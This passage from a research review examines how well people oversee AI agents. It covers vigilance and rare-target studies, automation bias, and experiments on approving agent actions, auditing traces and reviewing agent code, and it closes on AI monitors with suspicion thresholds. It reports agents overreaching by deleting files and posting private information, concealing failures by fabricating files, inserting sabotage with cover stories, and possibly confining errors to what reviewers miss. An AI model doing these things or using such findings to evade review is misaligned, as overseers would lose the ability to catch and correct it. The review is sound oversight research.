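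These proposals fit the arithmetic well, but the framework gives no figure for the load at which saturation begins. Each organisation would have to find its own. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the approval stream and comparing the share reviewers catch under normal load with the share they catch when they have enough time. However, if one in every 200 requests contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 100 requests an hour would see one every two hours, but would see a truly harmful request only about once in 100 hours if those occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000. She may well be more alert than usual during the test, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

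## Experiments on people who monitor automated systems

The review calculations use a fixed detection rate d, which is 0.6 in the example of the 200-agent company. Psychologists have measured how well people spot rare events since the 1940s, and in their experiments d changes with how long people have been watching, how rare the events are and what advice they have already received from a machine. The participants watched clocks, searched X-ray images or weighed advice from software, but none of them reviewed an AI agent.

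### Attention over a long watch

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his laboratory task, a pointer moved round a clock-like dial in regular steps, and the observer had to report occasional double steps. Sessions ran for more than two hours, and even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for that long, as *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes.

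*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. In the great majority of conditions, people were worse at telling signals from non-signals in the last part of the session than in the first. The average effect size was 0.71, which means the drop was 0.71 times a measure of the random variation in scores.

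Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, how well a person can tell a target from the background, from criterion, how much evidence they need before reporting one. A reviewer whose criterion has become stricter may still notice that a deletion looks odd but not report it, while a reviewer who has lost sensitivity no longer notices. Making it easier to flag an action might help in the first case, but probably not in the second.

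Thomson and colleagues argue that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity is a statistical artefact. Modern tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. When people adopt a stricter criterion, their hits fall but their false alarms, already near zero, barely can, so the usual formulas show a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to watch for words that name four-legged creatures and mixed in lures, words for creatures without four legs, to draw false alarms. When they compared responses to targets and lures only, the criterion still shifted, but sensitivity did not decline. Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to conclude that sensitivity never declines. Some recent analyses point to a further cause, lapses in which the observer stops responding altogether.

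An older explanation, especially relevant to agents, is that observers tend to overestimate how common targets are at first, then report fewer until their rate of reports matches the true rate of targets. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this as a major reason for the stricter criterion. If this holds for reviewers, someone whose agents cause harm once in 10,000 actions will learn to flag almost nothing, even if she isn't tired.

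The decline can also be small. In an experiment of their own, Feltmate and Klein found that sensitivity fell from about 0.905 to 0.886 over the session, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Misses when targets are rare

People can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have unlimited time to search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered displays that somewhat resembled airport X-ray images. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

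Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people who miss rare targets often see them, but only after pressing the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among up to 18 pictured objects, across 1,400 trials. Half of the participants had an extra key that reversed their previous answer. Those without it missed 10 per cent of tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31 per cent when 2 per cent did. Those with it missed 4 and 10 per cent, a rise that was not statistically significant, though the group had only ten people. Before their corrections, they had missed 27 per cent of the rare tools. This suggests a simple safeguard for agents, which is to delay execution briefly after approval so that the reviewer can take the approval back. It would not catch every mistake, because in harder searches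 people still miss rare targets even when they have to slow down and can correct themselves.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professional security officers also missed more targets when targets were rare. The evidence on radiologists is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study in which the rarity of disease had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy, and point out that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 images a day. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite later work in which trained radiologists did show the effect. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds per agent action spends about as long on each one as a fast radiologist spends on a scan, but reviews 960 actions in an eight-hour shift.

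People miss very rare targets much more often. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, and players spotted them in only 27 per cent of cases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. In the 200-agent company, harmful actions of all kinds make up 0.01 per cent of the total. If d were 0.27 there instead of 0.6, a reviewer reading a random 1 per cent of actions would catch a harmful one every 926 hours instead of every 417. Detection in a phone game is a poor basis for estimating d in an office, but the game shows that people who reliably find common problems can still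 miss rare ones.

Early explanations held that people miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner or become less willing to report one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead argues that searchers stop paying attention more often when targets are rare. This would fit well with the evidence for lapses of attention in vigilance experiments.

### Complacency and automation bias

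People also watch a machine less closely the more they trust it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants handled steering and fuel in a simplified flight simulation while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They noticed fewer of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises later work that treats this complacency as a matter of attention, since people look less at whatever they have left to the automation. This is reasonable for someone with several tasks. The office manager has her own work to do while the agent tidies the drive, and she has more reason to look away the longer it goes without an accident.

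Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied two kinds of error that people make with automated aids. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the aid raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's wrong advice even though other instruments contradict it. In a simulated flight task, participants with an aid made both kinds of error and missed events that participants with only the instruments caught. In the office example, the manager would commit an error of omission if she failed to stop a risky deletion because the monitor had not flagged it. She would commit an error of commission if the agent called "exports_old" a duplicate and she approved its deletion despite contrary evidence on her screen.

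Dratsch and colleagues measured a similar effect in radiologists in 2023, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives their design and results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the experimenters had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent, and very experienced radiologists from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

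The gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions probably comes partly from right suggestions helping the readers do better than they would have alone. But the most experienced group still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect could be smaller in practice if radiologists learn how often a real product errs, or larger if the product is right so often that they stop checking.

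A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers assess 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. This supports the finding that inexperienced readers are most at risk, but the study had too few readers to prove that experts are unaffected.

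Experience gives only partial protection when people oversee agents. A senior engineer who is an expert in her own code base may be a novice in the database that the agent has just changed.

### When people and AI do better together

A reviewer who sometimes follows bad advice may still improve the final result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the combination did better.

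| Combination compared with | Experiments included | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two alone | Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two alone | Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two alone | People better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
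| The better of the two alone | AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from a single research group, in both of which the AI was 73 per cent accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the combination 69, four points below the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the combination 90, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. Neither explanations of the AI's output nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference on average.

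Approving or refusing an agent's request is a choice between fixed options, the kind of task in which combinations of people and AI did worse. The results also imply that review becomes less useful as agents overtake their reviewers at the task itself. Both findings count against the claim that people keep agents safe, but the meta-analysis can't settle the question, because it compares average performance on whatever the experimenters measured, while human oversight is mostly meant to prevent rare and serious harm. A reviewer who wrongly refuses ten harmless requests but stops the deletion of the invoices lowers the agent's average accuracy, yet may well be worth employing. The results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a weak guide to any particular job.

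Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments handicapped their participants. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants typically did one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions g was 0.12, compared with −0.17 elsewhere, but neither value was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained itself, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

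None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so studies that gave it may also have differed in other ways. The pattern still makes sense, because a person who never learns which explanations were wrong cannot tell a good explanation from one that is merely fluent. In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. A manager who approves a deletion gets such a signal only if somebody notices that the folder is gone, perhaps months later. Auditors could provide better feedback by telling the person who approved each action what came of it.

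### Whether overseeing degrades the overseer

In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice its supervisor needs. Once a machine does the routine work, the operator watches it and takes over when it fails. To take over, she needs skill at the task and up-to-date knowledge of what is going on, both of which she would normally get from doing the work. The better the automation is, the less practice she gets, and the failures that remain are likely to be unusual. An office manager who has left the shared drive to an agent for a year may no longer remember that "exports_old" holds the only copies of two years of invoices.

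Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than people can read them, so reviewers start relying on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent summary. Because the agent also does the work, reviewers get less practice in the analysis needed to judge it, and over time they become passive approvers. Developers may then train the system on these approvals, so that it learns to produce confident, easily skimmed output that tired reviewers will accept. An agent might even learn which kinds of failure reviewers tend to miss and confine its mistakes to those.

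Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiment, and the steps in their argument rest on different kinds of evidence. Experiments like those with radiologists support the claim that people accept wrong advice. The claim that skills decline rests partly on studies of people who use AI for their own tasks. One of these found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. But the study didn't test people supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity doesn't show that the writers judged essays any worse. To apply these findings to people who review an agent's work, Mitchell and colleagues rely on analogy and on developers' own accounts of feeling bored and distant from the code.

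The idea that a system gets worse when it is trained on tired people's approvals is a hypothesis. It is plausible because experiments show that users prefer models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues present no measurement of a system that got worse this way. In tests, some agents have concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, but this doesn't establish whether an agent can work out what a particular overseer won't inspect.

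The slogan also confuses overseeing work with delegating it. In Bainbridge's argument, skill fades because the machine does the work, and it would fade just as fast if nobody oversaw the machine. An auditor who spends half her week doing the same work by hand might lose very little skill. A newcomer who has only approved an agent's work never built the skill, which may be the worse problem. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such users may never develop the foundations they need.

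They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions within a plan she has to keep in her head, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that people adapt when they find out how their decisions turned out. Usage records from coding agents can test more directly whether people approve more as they gain experience.

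### Countermeasures

Threat image projection, which many countries require in airport screening, inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to take remedial training. Becker and colleagues tested whether such planted items also help people find real targets.

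In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T, and the students got no feedback on these. For every 250 real displays, the experimenters then added 50 that contained a planted T and came with feedback. This raised the detection of real Ts without noticeably increasing false alarms. In the second experiment, 160 people looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted items were of one kind, people got better at finding that kind but not the other. In a third experiment, in which one letter made up 80 per cent of the planted targets and the other 20, detection of real targets rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, and did not inspect more of each display.

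A company that plants fake deletions in its approval queue may therefore get reviewers who are good at spotting deletions but no better at noticing a leaked customer list. Planted items also take up reviewing time. In the third experiment, they made up a quarter of the displays. At that rate, a reviewer with a fixed number of reviews would examine 25 per cent fewer real actions. Even with the 11 per cent relative improvement in detection from that experiment, she would catch about 17 per cent less harm. Planting fewer items might work better, and where every action needs approval anyway, planted items require extra staff but don't reduce coverage. They are also useful for measuring d.

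Grouping planted threats together may work as well as spreading them out. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the airport officers in the 2013 study found more threats in a set that contained many, and kept some of that improvement when threats became rare again. CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets* says that short bursts of planted images work, but that the images may not yet look real enough to make screeners think threats are more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several remedies in a 2007 study, only such bursts raised detection, but that they also raised false alarms, which is a serious drawback when harm is rare.

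Many other methods have failed to remove the effect of rarity in visual search. Becker and colleagues list forced delays before answering, displays split into two parts, and eye trackers that showed people which areas they had not yet looked at. Having two people search gives mixed results. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases made screening no more sensitive than adding a second reader did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports some success from misleading people about their performance, but an employer could hardly do this to its reviewers for long.

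The evidence for breaks is better. In addition to Mackworth's finding on half-hour rests, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. These breaks take up about a tenth of working time. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Alternating between assisted and unassisted work would also address Bainbridge's worry, because it keeps people in practice. However, the experiments on breaks do not test rotation, and moving a reviewer from one approval queue to another may refresh her much less than a rest would.

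Another remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one has already seen. But reviewers may still change their judgement once they see the machine's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When their confidence changed but their rating did not, the main reason was trust in the AI. The remedy also takes a lot of work when an agent's task has many steps. A manager can easily decide for herself whether to delete one folder, but to judge a 50-step reorganisation of the drive independently,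 she would have to plan much of it herself.

Training helps most when it builds knowledge of the work. Experience partly protected radiologists, and practice at finding knives in luggage images makes people better at recognising them, though less so when the knives look unfamiliar. Warnings seem to help very little. Fleck and Mitroff told participants that targets would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically, but those without the correction key still missed 31 per cent of targets. This suggests that Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias may do little to prevent errors.

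### How reviewing agents differs from these tasks

These experiments mostly lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, so they can't show how a year of approving requests affects a person. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described would take months to appear, and a single sitting of 30 trials is too short for it to develop or for people to gain the experience that might correct it.

Most of the tasks were also perceptual. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments are limited as a comparison for medical screening because their signals usually disappear in a moment, while a medical image stays until the reader moves on. A log entry stays too, and the reviewer can open the folder or ask a colleague what is in it, so with enough time she might do much better than a person watching a clock. But a person looking for a T knows exactly what a T looks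 like, whereas whether deleting "exports_old" is harmful depends on a backup schedule that may not appear in the log, however closely the reviewer reads it. Her detection rate could therefore be lower than in any of these experiments.

In the studies with AI advice, the machine made a suggestion and a person then decided. More than 95 per cent of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues examined worked this way. Approving a single request is fairly similar to this, but a person on the loop or an auditor has to find the problem without one clear suggestion to accept or reject.

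None of these tasks involved a system that tried to evade detection by the observer, as an agent following a planted instruction might. The experimenters sometimes supplied wrong advice, but they never altered the mammogram to match it.

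## Experiments on people who approve or watch AI agents

In several experiments from 2026, people oversaw AI agents directly by deciding whether to approve single requests, reviewing finished work or supervising several agents at once.

### Three ways of giving permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs for controlling an assistant that runs errands. The 113 participants lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which the assistant took 18 actions across email, travel and banking. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm a flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet,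 reading bank transactions, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting 8 run and sending 10 to the participant for approval. The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Every request described the action in plain language and included any amount or recipient.

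| Design | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model filter first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, with rule-writing |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model filter, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People asked to approve each action allowed 94 per cent of the required actions and 40 per cent of the overreach, so they could tell the two apart, but not very well.

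The standing rules did badly because participants used them to decide so little in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81 per cent), and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. Under these rules, they were asked about 199 overreach actions during the day and approved 133, or two thirds. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

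Choosing "ask" is understandable when a category mixes wanted and unwanted actions. A "never" rule for spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride. But all the private-information actions in the simulated day were overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked any wanted actions. Still, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, though they could not have known in advance that all its actions would be overreach.

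It is less clear why they then approved so much. Selection may explain part of it, because participants strict enough to choose "never" no longer saw those requests, which left more permissive participants to answer them. It can't explain all of it, because the table counts all the overreach actions, including those that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already dealt with the dangerous cases and read the remaining requests less warily. This is a guess, as Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

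The model filter sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have stopped 3 of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport. Human approval let those three actions go ahead. The model made its decisions only once, for one scripted day, so they are weak evidence of how reliable such filters are in general.

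Participants reported high control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them, though this doesn't prove they felt equally in control. People with standing rules nevertheless let through about 50% more overreach than people who approved every action. A company would therefore learn little about how much overreach its staff let through by asking whether they feel in control of their agents.

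### What the permission experiment leaves open

Yan decided what counted as overreach, and not everyone would agree. Many travellers would be glad of the call to the airport, and some people may have wanted the insurance. Of the people who had to approve each action, 88 per cent approved the call. Excluding it, that group blocked 68 per cent of the overreach instead of 60.

Differences of opinion do not explain all the approvals, though. Before the simulated day, participants had said how an assistant should handle examples of similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the overreach requests matched an example to which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have approved without much thought.

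The session took about 11 minutes, with no real money or accounts at stake. Participants who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each decision. Someone whose own bank records were involved might well take longer. But 18 requests are too few to produce much approval fatigue, so the experiment can't show what happens after weeks of requests.

Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan extended recruitment for the standing-rules group alone, which added 19 of its 35 members. When Yan repeated the analysis with only the originally randomised participants, standing rules did slightly worse, blocking 25 points less overreach than approval of every action. The extra recruitment therefore doesn't explain the main result.

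### Reading an agent's trace

An approval request covers one action, and Yan's requests described that action accurately. An auditor usually has to look for the problem herself in a trace, the record of an agent's steps and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this task with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

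In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could follow its plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Even with all this information, participant and agent together failed in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

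Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary, which the researchers prepared by hand for finished tasks. Participants caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a "specification". The specification was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, plus the assumptions the agent had made, such as which ticket price applied. Each format came with different tasks, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

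Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it shows that the agent visited the right site and compared the right things, but doesn't show whether it carried out each step correctly, so a sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result. A flowchart for the deletion of "exports_old" might read "find large unused folders, check for duplicates, delete", and the manager would have no reason to object.

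In the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace, linked each requirement to the evidence, and compared this version with the ordinary trace. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with specification |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
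| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is too small to mean much with 12 people. The paper's averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy improved slightly because they also rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the specification. They seemed to find errors faster with the specification, but the confidence interval for that effect includes zero.

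The rise in confidence is more worrying because it occurred specifically when participants had missed an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the interface's green ticks caused it. The interface displayed a tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's own trace recorded it as met, even if this was false. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

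Involving people earlier may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which taking part in the agent's planning did not help users trust the agent appropriately. Explanations help reviewers follow a long record, and participants who saw only disconnected evidence felt lost. But these results don't show that presenting explanations better raises the detection rate, and a team that judged its audit tool by its auditors' confidence would be misled.

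### Planted flaws in code

Code review should be a favourable case for human checking, because the reviewer can run the code and see what it does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

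Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the other 43 escaped:

| What happened | Silent defects missed |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| The participant did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
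| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

So most participants did check something, but often their checks could not have revealed the flaw. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code left out refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero, but participants had to think of that test. Some asked the agent to check its own code. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that this can look like verification even though no one has independently judged where the code might fail.

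Confidence was again a poor guide to success, as participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent), presumably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by keyboard activity could therefore reward the less effective ones.

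Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits the evidence on radiologists, whose knowledge of the work partly protected them.

Feedback may have helped too. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, though no more frequent. Some of the gain could have come from practice or from suspicion of the experimenters. One participant said the results had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions".

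Any alertness that follows a failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds, reviewers of reliable agents may have lost that alertness by the next failure, since they may see hundreds of correct actions in between.

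The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on which flaws the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. Real projects are much larger than these exercises, which makes flaws harder to find, but their teams may have better tests and second reviewers.

Deliberate sabotage may be harder still to catch. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment with over 100 developers, reported in *Coding with "Enemy"* (Ye, Zou and colleagues, 2026), in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that the agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code, so a warning is of limited use if the person who receives it can dismiss it with a click. Most failures came from minimal review, but in 22 per cent the agent had supplied a plausible cover story.

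### One person with several agents

Most of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed ran two to four coding agent sessions at once, and three was the most common number. They also cite measurements in which a coding agent produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. If three agents wrote continuously, one person could read about 4 to 5 per cent of their output, even if she did nothing else.

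Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a dashboard for developers who run several AI agents at once. It plans the work, logs what each agent does and alerts the developer when one is stuck, has a question or reports that it has finished. Sixteen developers worked through two sets of six programming tickets, one set with the dashboard and one without, in blocks of 20 minutes. With the dashboard, they completed 63 per cent more tickets per minute, and the average peak number of agents running at once rose from 2.3 to 3.3. They also spent less effort keeping track of the agents.

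Participants' sense of control did not change significantly, going from 3.9 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, and neither did their ratings of how well their interventions had worked. Nine of the 16 saw no difference in how easy the agents' output was to verify. Some felt they knew the code less well because they no longer switched between sessions by hand, which had forced them to work out what each agent was doing. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting the work closely. Alerts that an agent is stuck are useful, but they don't catch an agent that is doing the wrong thing without getting stuck.

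This experiment cannot show how many errors people miss as the number of agents grows. Long and colleagues did not systematically vary that number, ask participants to review the code or measure whether they verified it correctly. They cite a six-week trial with three research agents that reported a heavier oversight burden, but that does not measure how many errors people catch. A proper test would give the same people one, three and ten agents with the same planted faults, and count how many faults they caught each time.

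Studies of people who supervise robots and drones only partly fill the gap. The robotics estimate that one operator could command eight to twelve robots covers how many machines a person can direct, not how many of their mistakes she would notice. A robot that has stopped or left its route is also fairly easy to spot on a display, whereas an agent that has misread a refund rule looks the same as one that has read it correctly. A person can therefore probably keep more agents busy than she can check.

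### Measured detection rates and what a security gate needs

| Experiment | What people had to stop | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | Overreach | 142 of 238 (60%) |
| Yan, model filter first | Overreach | 166 of 308 (54%) |
| Yan, standing rules | Overreach | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Wrong answers | 26 of 48 (54%) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in code | 28 of 71 (39%) |

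The rates measure different things and are not estimates of d for any particular office, but the 60 per cent assumed for the 200-agent company matches the best of them. At that rate, reviewers who read every action would still let a harmful one through about every six hours. To miss only one in 30 days of continuous operation, they would have to catch 99.7 per cent of harmful actions.

Yan's participants who had to review every action also wrongly refused about 6 per cent of those the task required. At that rate, the company's reviewers would refuse about 236 harmless actions an hour, and only about 1 refusal in 1,000 would stop a harmful action.

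The experiments were unrealistic in ways that could overstate or understate how well people catch faults in practice. Faults made up 39 per cent of the actions in Yan's simulated day and half of the answers in the final trace study. The research on rare targets suggests that people would miss a larger share of faults if only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful. But most participants had little to lose from a mistake, and a reviewer responsible for real invoices may take more care.

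Catching half of ordinary errors is well worthwhile, particularly when someone can undo the rest. But an attacker can try again. If reviewers have a 60 per cent chance of stopping each planted instruction, and the attempts are independent, at least one of three gets through 78 per cent of the time. To keep that chance below 5 per cent over ten attempts, reviewers would have to catch about 99.5 per cent of planted instructions. Even if the company shut the agent down after the first refusal, the attacker's first attempt would still succeed 40 per cent of the time.

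Yan's participants were much better protected when they committed themselves in advance. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreach actions they covered, but also blocked 11 required ones. This result depended on Yan having assigned every action to the right category beforehand. Yan also built a working system in which a language model assigns tools to categories from their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, that system failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have.

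## Tests of AI systems that check other AI systems for human reviewers

In the experiments, people stopped between 39 and 60 per cent of the faults they were shown, and in a company with hundreds of agents, people never see most actions. The main proposal for extending human review is to have an AI monitor read everything and people judge only what it flags.

### From log entry to verdict

Suppose the agent that is tidying the shared drive tries to delete "exports_old". The system around the agent logs the proposed command with the manager's original request, and the monitor uses both to give the deletion a suspicion score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the company's thresholds, the system immediately runs commands that score below 0.3, blocks those above 0.9, and queues the rest for a person to review. The manager therefore sees this deletion and can refuse it. An engineer can then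 use the manager's decision to adjust the monitor by moving a threshold, adding a rule about folders without a current backup, or retraining it on that decision.

Lower thresholds for flagging catch more harm but produce more false alarms, and when harm is rare, nearly all flags are false. Users abandon a tool that interrupts them too often. When OpenAI trained an AI system to review code, it accepted that the system would miss slightly more flaws in return for fewer false alarms.

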